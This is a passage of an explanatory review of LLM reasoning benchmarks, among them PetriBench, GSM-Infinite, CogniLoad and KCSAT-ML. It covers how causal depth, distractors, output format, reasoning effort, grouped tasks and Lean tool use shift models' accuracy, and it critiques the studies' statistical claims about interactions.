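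Causal depth and the distractor factor set the difficulty. Causal depth determines how much of the net affects the answer. In MinimumTokenSteps, it equals the number of firings required, which is 20 to 50 in the Easy tier and 140 to 170 in the Hard tier. The distractor factor determines how much structure the program adds without changing the answer, relative to the size of the part that affects it. ReachableMarkings has no distractor factor because any added transition that can fire may change the count.

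Each of the three tiers has 1,600 questions: 400 on MinimumTokenSteps, 400 on ReachableMarkings, 400 on liveness, and 400 split between Deadlock and Boundedness. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy, since half of the questions are yes-or-no. In five of the six tasks, each tier raises both controls together, so the tier scores can show that accuracy falls and that the ranking changes, but not whether the two controls interact.

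### Equal on Easy, far apart on Hard

Koussios and colleagues tested 36 configurations. Each was a model at one level of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much text the model may generate while working on a problem. All 36 were less accurate on Hard than on Easy. The table shows the accuracy of five configurations, in percent.

| Model and effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
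| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 96.8 | 74.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 95.3 | 80.9 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 84.3 | 70.0 | 58.1 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks first on Easy and 13th on Hard. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort rises from 13th on Easy to fifth on Hard. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol are 0.4 points apart on Easy, well within sampling error, and 36.5 points apart on Hard, more than 20 standard errors.

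Compression near the ceiling doesn't explain this gap. On Easy, both models give between 27 and 30 correct answers for each wrong one, and 1,600 questions are enough to rule out a large hidden difference between them. From Easy to Hard, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 43 for Gemini and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the harder questions affect the models differently on the log-odds scale too. This interaction between model and difficulty doesn't show whether causal depth and distractors interact with each other.

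The breakdown by task shows where the two models part ways.

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Easy → Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Easy → Hard |
|---|---|---|
| MinimumTokenSteps | 98.5 → 7.8 | 91.8 → 53.2 |
| ReachableMarkings | 91.0 → 29.0 | 98.2 → 86.2 |
| L0 liveness | 100.0 → 67.5 | 99.5 → 91.0 |
| L4 liveness | 99.5 → 78.0 | 98.5 → 91.0 |
| Deadlock | 99.5 → 55.5 | 99.0 → 92.0 |
| Boundedness | 96.5 → 55.5 | 94.5 → 69.0 |

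Gemini's 7.8% on MinimumTokenSteps may partly reflect its output limit of 65,536 tokens per answer, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's limit. At medium effort, Gemini scored 36.8% on the same questions. The published counts of cut-off answers combine all tasks and tiers, so they don't show how many occurred on this task, but anyone could check the raw outputs, which the team has released. Using the medium-effort figure for this task would raise Gemini's Hard score to about 48.5%, still 29 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

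These results cover models available in September 2026. The team maintains an online leaderboard for later ones.

### Why one number describes hard results less well

Koussios and colleagues also measured how well a single number per model summarizes its results across tasks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of task scores that captures the most variation between models. If a model's lead on one task always came with a proportional lead on the others, this combination would capture all the variation. It captured 91.7% on Easy, 87.3% on Medium and 78.9% on Hard.

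On Easy, the strongest models do well on every task and the weakest do badly on most, so one number describes each model fairly well. On Hard, even strong models fail on different tasks. At high effort, Grok 4.6 solved 76.8% of the MinimumTokenSteps questions and 22.8% of the ReachableMarkings questions, while Claude Opus 5 solved 46.5% and 82.0%, respectively. Averaging each model's two scores would hide Grok's 30-point lead on MinimumTokenSteps and Claude's 59-point lead on ReachableMarkings.

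The errors also differ by task. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 2,960 wrong answers by their earliest mistake. In MinimumTokenSteps, most of these answers first went wrong by misapplying the firing rules, for example by overlooking an arc. ReachableMarkings had a much larger share of mistakes in counting states or removing duplicates. People did not check all the labels, but the pattern fits what the tasks require.

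Scores at chance level probably account for part of the decline in shared variance. On Hard Boundedness, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna scored exactly 50.0% at all three effort levels, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. When a task is too hard for most models, many of the differences between their scores are noise, which no combination of tasks can capture. The team resampled the questions and found that the decline was too large to be due to chance in which questions it had drawn. That test doesn't separate the effect of models having distinct strengths from the effect of scores near chance.

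Even on Hard, most of the variation is shared. Models' average scores over all tiers also correlate closely with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines other benchmarks (rank correlation 0.94 over 28 configurations).

### Which control does the damage

The team varied the two controls separately by running GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort on a grid for each task that has both, with 50 questions per cell. Accuracy fell fairly smoothly in most grids. On Deadlock, added distractors hurt Gemini far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On MinimumTokenSteps, distractors hurt GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Gemini, which lost accuracy mainly as causal depth increased. The two models can therefore fail the same Hard question for different reasons.

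Koussios and colleagues describe these results as trends and don't compare any cell with an additive prediction. Their design would complicate that comparison, because the distractor factor sets the number of distractors in proportion to the causal part of the net. In a Deadlock net, where processes compete for resources, a factor of 0.8 gives 16 distractor steps for 20 places and 32 for 40. Raising the depth at a fixed factor therefore also adds distractors, which could make the combination of depth and distractors look especially harmful even if every added element had the same effect.

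The cells are also small, so an estimate of their interaction would be imprecise. If four cells had accuracies of 95%, 85%, 80% and 50%, the 95% interval for the interaction, as an odds ratio, would run from just over one-sixth of the estimate to nearly six times the estimate. A model can score 50% on the yes-or-no tasks by guessing, so the usual log-odds formula would also need a correction for guessing.

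### Longer texts and more distractors

*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of operations in a word problem and the length of its text independently. Its program builds each problem from a graph of quantities, then lengthens the text to 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens by adding quantities that depend on the relevant ones but never affect the answer. These additions look like the rest of the problem, so a search tool that finds relevant passages in other long-text benchmarks can't filter them out.

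Without the added text, accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve as the number of operations grows. On the hardest type of problem, accuracy first dropped below 50% at 6 operations for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for GPT-4o and 100 for DeepSeek-R1. For three models of very different ability, a sigmoid curve fitted the results on medium problems with an R² above 0.98. If the curve is logistic, each additional operation lowers a given model's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount.

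For the longer texts, the team tested ten models and added up each model's accuracy across all operation counts. Every 100 points in this total correspond to roughly one more operation the model can handle.

| Model | Score at 8,000 tokens | Rank | Score at 32,000 tokens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,182 | 1 | 813 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 935 | 2 | 314 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 927 | 3 | 564 | 2 |
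| Llama 3.1 70B | 479 | 7 | 356 | 4 |

DeepSeek-V3 lost two thirds of its score and fell behind Llama 3.1 70B, which had scored only half as high as DeepSeek-V3 at 8,000 tokens. The models are from 2024, and the comparison excludes reasoning models, which were too slow or expensive to run on long texts.

Zhou and colleagues describe the decline as sharper in longer texts, but they report separate trends and no test of interaction. The effects of text length and number of operations would be additive in log-odds if longer texts only shifted the curve towards fewer operations, but they would interact if longer texts also made the curve steeper. The summed scores can't distinguish these cases. They also can't separate the effect of length from that of distractors, because the texts are lengthened by adding irrelevant quantities.

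*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls the number of distractors in each problem. In one experiment, six models attempted problems with two to five reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems per condition. On five-step problems, Grok-3 Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

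These figures count a solution as correct only if every written step is valid and it includes no unnecessary quantity. A solution that fails either test is marked wrong even if its final answer is right. The share of correct final answers stayed relatively high, so the result is good evidence that distractors lead these models to do unnecessary work, but weaker evidence that distractors cause wrong answers.

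Yang and colleagues do claim an interaction. They model the error rate E as a power of the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3 Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems, and conclude that distractors do more harm in deeper reasoning. The quoted accuracies don't fit the larger exponent. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rises from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.42, which gives δ = ln(1.42) / ln(15) ≈ 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 and push it above 200%. Distractors may still do more harm in deeper problems, but the published exponents aren't enough to show it. A power law for errors also uses a different scale from log-odds, and the team ran no test on the log-odds scale.

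### A three-way grid with a token limit

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varies its puzzles along three axes and covers all 140 combinations of settings. Each puzzle introduces several people with attributes such as sock colour and favourite music. A series of statements, such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music", then changes these attributes. At the end, the model has to give one attribute of one person.

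The puzzles vary along three axes. The difficulty level, from 1 to 10, sets the number of people and attributes and the complexity of the statements. The number of statements ranges from 20 to 250, and the share of them that change the person in question ranges from 5% to 95%. The team tested 22 models, using 100 puzzles per cell for most of the open models and 10 for the others.

The number of statements had the largest effect on accuracy. GPT-5 solved all the puzzles with 20 statements and 76% of those with 250, while o3's accuracy fell from 99% to 68%. No other model solved more than half of the longest puzzles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% at the lowest difficulty to 82% at the highest.

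Kaiser and colleagues fitted a log-odds formula to each model:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β_d × d + β_N × log₁₀(N) + β_ρ × ρ + β_ρ² × ρ²

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, d the difficulty level, N the number of statements and ρ the share of them that are relevant. The formula has no interaction terms. The team leaves interactions to future work, although the grid would allow a test for them. The next table shows the formula's predictions for GPT-5 when half of the statements are relevant, calculated from the published coefficients.

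| | 20 statements | 250 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 1 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| Difficulty 10 | 99% | 28% |

Two modest losses can combine into a collapse without any interaction, as with Qwen3.5-27B on GSM-AB. For puzzles with difficulty 10 and 250 statements, the formula predicts an average accuracy of about 44% across all seven levels of relevance. The published error counts imply that GPT-5's real accuracy on these puzzles was between 29% and 59%. The prediction falls within this range, but the range is too wide to rule out an interaction.

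Many of these failures occurred because the prompt and answer together could not exceed about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 exceeded this limit on 32 of its 1,400 puzzles. All 32 had 250 statements, and 29 of them were also at the highest difficulty level. Only 70 puzzles had both 250 statements and the highest difficulty, so GPT-5 failed at least 41% of them because of the limit. The scoring program classified 317 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 349 wrong answers as caused by the limit. Rerunning the puzzles with a higher limit could show how much of the collapse remains.

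Most models unexpectedly did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant and improved when the share was higher or lower. One likely reason is that the total number of statements is fixed, so adding distractors makes a puzzle harder but also removes relevant steps, which makes it easier. For example, a puzzle with 250 statements, 5% of them relevant, contains only about 12 changes to the person in question.

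In the plots, this dip is deeper at higher difficulty and shallower in longer puzzles. A constant log-odds penalty could explain the deeper dip. The shallower dip is harder to explain that way for a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which falls from 89% at 20 statements to 48% at 100, because the same penalty should lower the score by more points at 48% than at 89%. Length and distractors may therefore do less harm together than expected, contrary to the usual claim, but Kaiser and colleagues did not test for this interaction.

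### Output format as an added load

A required output format can also make a problem harder without changing the mathematics. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked four models to solve problems in either ordinary prose or JSON. The JSON version required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each checked step and the answer. Fan used 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MATH-Hard, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

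The last column of the table is a prediction calculated from the published percentages, assuming that JSON lowers the log-odds by the same amount on both sets.

| Model | GSM8K, prose → JSON | MATH-Hard, prose → JSON | Predicted for JSON on MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 → 95.0 | 89.3 → 88.7 | 83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 → 96.0 | 88.7 → 52.5 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 → 92.0 | 56.2 → 44.0 | 62 |
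| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 → 91.0 | 62.3 → 34.3 | 47 |

On GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. On MATH-Hard, it lowered Haiku's score by 36 points and GPT-4o mini's by 28. The constant penalty predicts a drop of about 15 points for GPT-4o mini, and the difference between its predicted score of 47% and its observed score of 34% is within sampling error. Haiku's score is much further from the prediction, at roughly 2.4 standard errors.

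Fan reports a significant interaction between difficulty and model capability on the log-odds scale (logistic regression, p = 0.0038). Like the PetriBench result, this interaction concerns differences between models, so it does not show whether two structural axes interact.

Haiku and Sonnet have almost the same accuracy on MATH-Hard when they can write freely, yet differ by 36 points when they answer in JSON. Fan attributes this gap to Sonnet having more spare capacity. But Fan defines capability as accuracy on free-form answers, and by that measure the two models are nearly equal. Without a separate measure of spare capacity, the explanation can't predict which of two similar models will stay accurate in a given format.

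Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that were cut off at the token limit. GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the limit and no answers were cut off, so truncation isn't the only cause. Both models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could solve the problem in prose first and then convert the solution to JSON. A prose prompt that asked for the same details as the JSON version lowered Haiku's accuracy by only 8 points, which suggests that the longer instructions were not the main problem.

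Fan found a smaller drop in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME competition problems, or seven fewer correct answers out of 133. The drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### When longer problems are not harder

In *SKYLENAGE Technical Report*, Hu Wei, Ze Xu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) tested 15 models on 100 reasoning problems and found that errors were only weakly related to a problem's length or number of mathematical symbols. Other studies have found that longer or more complex problems cause more errors. The correlation was about 0.2 for both measures, but with 100 problems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 0.4. The hardest problem, which no model solved, was 20 characters long.

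The team's result shows that text length is a poor measure of how much work a problem takes. The team did not vary length alone, and it chose problems that need insight more than long calculation, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments in which a program adds operations or updates one at a time.

PetriBench gives a more controlled example. On a quarter of the questions, Koussios and colleagues compared their compact list with PNML, a wordier standard format for Petri nets. On Hard, PNML made the prompts almost four times as long, but the average accuracy of four models rose from 29.9% to 36.5%. The nets and questions were the same, so the more explicit description apparently helped more than the extra length hurt.

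The models the Alibaba team tested differed more clearly in how the share of digits in a problem affected them. From the problems with the lowest share of digits to those with the highest, errors rose by about 92% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% for GPT-5. Errors hardly changed for Grok 4 and fell slightly for Qwen3-235B. Similarly, longer numbers affected two models very differently in GSM-AB.

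The ranking also changed on the hardest fifth of the problems. GPT-5 led overall with 81%, but GPT-5 Chat, which was not among the top five overall, led on these problems with 35% to GPT-5's 30%. That is a difference of one problem out of 20. PetriBench's rank changes are much better supported because each tier has 1,600 questions.

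## How reasoning effort and tools move the breaking point

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% on the Hard tier of PetriBench at its extra high effort setting. At medium effort, it scored 31.3% on the same questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A low score on hard questions can therefore reflect the test settings as much as a limit of the model.

### One model at three levels of effort

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Koussios and colleagues report for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column applies the breaking-point definition that Golsefid used for rewritten problems, with accuracy on the Easy tier as the baseline and 80% of that accuracy as the threshold.

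| Effort | Easy | Medium | Hard | First tier below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 82.7 | 52.5 | 31.3 | Medium |
| High | 92.9 | 81.4 | 59.8 | Hard |
| Extra high | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 | None |

Each increase in effort moves the breaking point up by one tier. At extra high effort, the Hard score is less than a point above its 77.1% threshold, so slightly harder questions would probably push it below the threshold and bring the breaking point back. The share of wrong answers on Hard fell from 68.7% at medium effort to 22.2% at extra high effort, so about two thirds of the failures at medium effort depended on the effort setting.

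The gain varied widely by task. On Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.8% to 86.2% on ReachableMarkings, where the model must count possible states, and from 9.0% to 53.2% on MinimumTokenSteps, where it must find the shortest route to a target. On the yes-or-no task Boundedness, it reached 69.0%, four points more than at high effort, a difference within sampling error.

Other models gained less. Grok 4.6 rose from 52.6% at medium effort to 56.5% at extra high. Claude Opus 5 rose from 58.1% to 71.8% at high effort, then stayed at 71.7%. In that last step, its score on MinimumTokenSteps rose from 46.5% to 54.8%, but its score on ReachableMarkings fell from 82.0% to 72.2%, a drop of more than three standard errors. Koussios and colleagues don't explain the fall. It may have happened because longer answers hit the 128,000-token limit more often. Effort labels also aren't comparable across model families,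 because settings with similar names produce very different amounts of text.

The team also switched GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning off for a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 54.3% at medium effort to 25.7%, even though the prompt still asked for a written explanation. The model sometimes wrote as much visible text as it had used for internal reasoning. The team read these explanations and found that many stated a count or a conclusion without deriving it. Dropping the request for an explanation made no significant difference at either setting.

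### Longer answers at the same setting

Higher effort produces longer answers and better scores, but on most tasks a long answer deserves little more trust than a short one. When Koussios and colleagues compared answers within each difficulty tier, length correlated positively with correctness on all six tasks. This comparison mixed models and effort settings, however. After they removed the differences between models and between questions, the correlation nearly vanished for most tasks.

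Suppose a model writes about 10,000 tokens per answer at medium effort and is right 30% of the time, and writes about 40,000 at extra high effort and is right 78% of the time. In the combined data, longer answers are right much more often. But if length is unrelated to correctness within each setting, a user comparing two answers from the same setting can't use length to tell which is more likely to be right.

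A model can write more because it is checking its work, or because it made a mistake and had to start again. Checking should make a correct answer more likely, while a mistake suggests that one is less likely, so the two may roughly cancel out. The correlations can't confirm this explanation.

MinimumTokenSteps was the exception, since longer answers from the same model were more often correct. The Hard questions in this task require tracing a long route, and a short answer may skip part of it. Wrong answers tended to be too low, which fits this explanation. No valid route can be shorter than the minimum, so a model whose answer was too low must have missed necessary firings or used some that the rules forbid.

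Koussios and colleagues also report that higher effort reduced errors in searching, counting and drawing conclusions, while the number of misapplied firing rules stayed about the same. Sampling may explain part of this contrast, because the team examined at most three wrong answers for each combination of model setting, tier, task and answer type. On MinimumTokenSteps, where misapplied rules are the main error, even GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort made far more than three mistakes in every tier. The sample could therefore contain the same number of these errors before and after a large improvement.

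### Several tasks in one prompt

How much a model reasons about a problem can also change when the effort setting stays the same. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) puts several unrelated tasks, unchanged, into one prompt and scores each answer separately. A mistake on one task doesn't make the answer to another wrong, so errors can't accumulate from task to task and lower the scores.

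The table shows accuracy per task, in percent, when a model received tasks one at a time and six at a time. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The R1 models are small models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond, alone → six together | GSM8K, alone → six together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | 89.5 → 88.7 | not tested |
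| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2 → 79.2 | 97.4 → 97.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7 → 56.4 | 95.2 → 91.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5 → 51.8 | 96.1 → 95.9 |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 60.8 → 48.1 | 92.8 → 91.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7 → 53.4 | 95.4 → 95.2 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1 → 23.6 | 91.4 → 87.5 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 47.7 → 32.1 | 89.5 → 81.8 |

Qwen3 14B's score barely dropped on GSM8K but fell nearly ten points on GPQA-Diamond. Judged on GSM8K alone, the model would have seemed to handle six tasks as well as one.

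In a stricter test, the team used only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts. It measured single-task accuracy on fresh runs, so lucky successes during selection couldn't inflate the drop. When a prompt contained ten such tasks from GPQA-Diamond, every model lost accuracy, including Claude Opus 5, which lost about seven points. The table shows a loss of 0.9 points for Opus 5, but that figure comes from smaller groups of tasks and covers all the questions, including some the model solves only occasionally.

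Li and colleagues propose that models have an implicit budget for reasoning and spread it too thinly when a prompt contains several tasks. To measure this in the seven open models, they labelled the tasks and counted the tokens each model spent on each label. The ratio of tokens per task in a group of *k* to tokens for the same task alone roughly followed a power law:

r(k) = T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

The median exponent *m* was −0.54, at which a model would keep 38% of its usual reasoning with six tasks and 29% with ten. Qwen3.8 27B, which lost the least accuracy of the seven models on GPQA-Diamond, had a median exponent of −0.15 and would keep 71% with ten tasks.

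Models cut their reasoning by about the same share on long and short tasks, but the long tasks needed a larger share of it. For example, a model might usually write 1,000 tokens on a task that needs 300, and 8,000 on a task that needs 6,000. In a group of six, it writes only 380 and 3,040 tokens, so it still solves the first task but fails the second. In most of the comparisons, accuracy fell most on the tasks with the longest reasoning. On two sets of questions that need little reasoning, grouping even improved most models' scores.

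The team tested the explanation by giving a model one task at a time and stopping its reasoning after as many tokens as it had used on that task in a group. Accuracy fell, again mostly on the long tasks, so shortened reasoning is enough to cause this kind of failure. But the forced stop lowered accuracy more than grouping did, probably because it cut the model off mid-calculation, so the test can't show how much of the original drop came from shorter reasoning. Distraction by the other tasks could still contribute. Golikov and colleagues blamed interference from earlier reasoning for a similar drop on grouped competition problems, but the token counts make reduced effort a more likely cause than their experiment suggested.

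Three other results limit the explanation:

- The team didn't measure Claude Opus 5's reasoning task by task. Its total output per task fell by only 18% in groups of six, so the evidence for a shrinking budget is thinner for this model.
- Three training stages of the model OLMo 3 7B shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy. The token count alone doesn't determine the result.
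- Very few responses reached the length limit, but the scoring program couldn't read 2.3% of the responses on GPQA-Diamond, and 20% for the worst combination of model and group size. Formatting failures may therefore account for part of the largest drops.

When the group size changed, mostly the same tasks suffered for a given model (a correlation of 0.81, corrected for noise). The correlation between models was much weaker, at 0.24, so a tester has to find the fragile tasks for each model separately. Li and colleagues did this and put the fragile tasks into smaller groups, which kept average accuracy at the level of single-task prompts and used 43% fewer tokens. The average excludes the AIME competition problems, because nearly all of them had to stay in prompts of their own.

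### Which problems gain from extra computation

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) sorts problems by how hard people find them. It uses 339 mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam, each with a published error rate based on hundreds of thousands of examinees. Models first had to answer without any working. They then tried the problems again with a prompt that allowed reasoning, a higher effort setting or a version of the model trained to reason.

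The benefit shrinks quickly for GPT-5.1. With reasoning turned off, it scored 8.8% when it could write only the answer and 15.0% when it could show its work.

| GPT-5.1's reasoning setting | Average tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Off, working allowed | 691 | 15.0% |
| Low | 1,916 | 73.7% |
| Medium | 3,933 | 90.0% |
| High | 6,587 | 93.2% |

The first 1,200 additional tokens raised the score by 59 points, and the last 2,700 by three.

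Park and colleagues report that the models wrote about 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point of human error, but that the gain in accuracy peaked on moderately difficult problems. The next table shows the models' pooled accuracies. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose.

| Examinees who got the problem wrong | Answer only | With extra computation | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
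|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 45.7% | 83.0% | 37.3 | 5.8 |
| 51–75% | 32.5% | 69.7% | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| 76% or more | 25.3% | 58.6% | 33.3 | 4.2 |

The peak isn't visible in these three broad groups. The gain in points is the same for the two easier groups and slightly smaller for the hardest, while the gain in odds falls steadily as difficulty increases. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the scale and on how finely the tester divides the problems. The models used more tokens on the hardest problems and gained less from them on either scale.

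Extra computation made some very hard problems solvable. On the 23 problems that at least 93% of examinees got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solved none when it could give only an answer. With a prompt that let it work through each problem, it solved nine. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a quarter of the size, solved six with that prompt, so being able to reason mattered more than model size on these problems.

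Models did worse on some easier problems when given extra computation. Among the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, Park and colleagues counted those that a model usually solved without extra computation but usually failed with it. On one of them, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, at the lower setting. At the higher setting, it wrote several thousand tokens and answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts.

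Such cases were rare. The team first counted 11 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by comparing two differently trained versions of each model. When they compared each model only with itself, they found 3 for each. GPT-OSS-120B had 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 2, so the share was between 1% and 2% for all four models. A few of these could be chance, since a model that solves a problem about half the time can easily succeed in most attempts at one setting and fail in most at the other. The evidence that extra reasoning hurts on easy problems is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps on hard ones.

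### When a program does the arithmetic

A tool can move the breaking point without additional reasoning. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, the models also solved the GSM-AB problems by writing a short program in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A computer then ran the program. The table compares correct answers out of 100 in the four corner cells.

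| Model and method | 3 digits, 2 operations | 3 digits, 6 operations | 6 digits, 2 operations | 6 digits, 6 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, ordinary language | 99 | 87 | 73 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Lean | 100 | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary language | 99 | 97 | 95 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lean | 99 | 96 | 100 | 94 |

With Lean, Qwen3.5-27B's collapse in the hardest cell almost disappears. Longer numbers don't lower its score at two operations, and they lower it by only three points at six. The model could evidently work out what to calculate in most of these problems, and its failures in ordinary language came mainly from the calculation. However, Liu and Ran tested these models only with internal thinking disabled, so their results can't show how much of the 71-point gap a model could close by reasoning longer without a tool.

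Training on Python solutions helped about as much as training on Lean. Liu and Ran trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, with solutions in ordinary language, Python or Lean. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, the ordinary-language version scored 38.4%, the Python version 95.0% and the Lean version 94.6%.

Running a program removes calculation errors, but the model still has to write the correct expression. For the pencil problem, the program should compute 6 × 12 − 50 = 22. If the model writes 6 × (12 − 50) instead, Lean returns −228 without an error, because it evaluates the expression as written and can't check it against the problem.

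Such failures can be common, as they were for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study. Liu and Ran trained it to write Lean programs and tested it on 400 problems for each number of operations.

| Operations | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Ran but gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 44.0% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 28.3% | 65.7% |
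| 6 | 91.5% | 19.5% | 72.0% |

At six operations, more than 90% of the programs ran, but fewer than 20% gave the right answer. A constant error rate per operation would predict 0.865³ = 65% correct, so the model made more errors per operation as the problems grew. Most of the wrong programs probably combined the quantities incorrectly, but Liu and Ran didn't separate this error from others, such as the model doing part of the calculation itself and writing a wrong result into the program.

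Longer numbers also continued to lower this model's accuracy with Lean, although the computer did the arithmetic. On problems with five or six operations, accuracy fell by about five points for each additional digit. The model may have copied long numbers incorrectly, or the different wording of the six-digit problems may have caused errors.

### Long proofs and single answers

Length alone is not a fixed barrier, since AI systems that work with a proof checker have produced correct arguments far longer than any solution in these tests. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with the company's model Claude (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

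A proof checker tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones, so a system can discard a faulty step and try again. If a model gets a step right only half the time, ten independent attempts give it a 99.9% chance of at least one valid version, which the checker identifies. The finished proof omits the failed attempts, so its length is weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes. A model that answers a word problem once, without tools, has to find its own errors, and any error it misses can make the final answer wrong.
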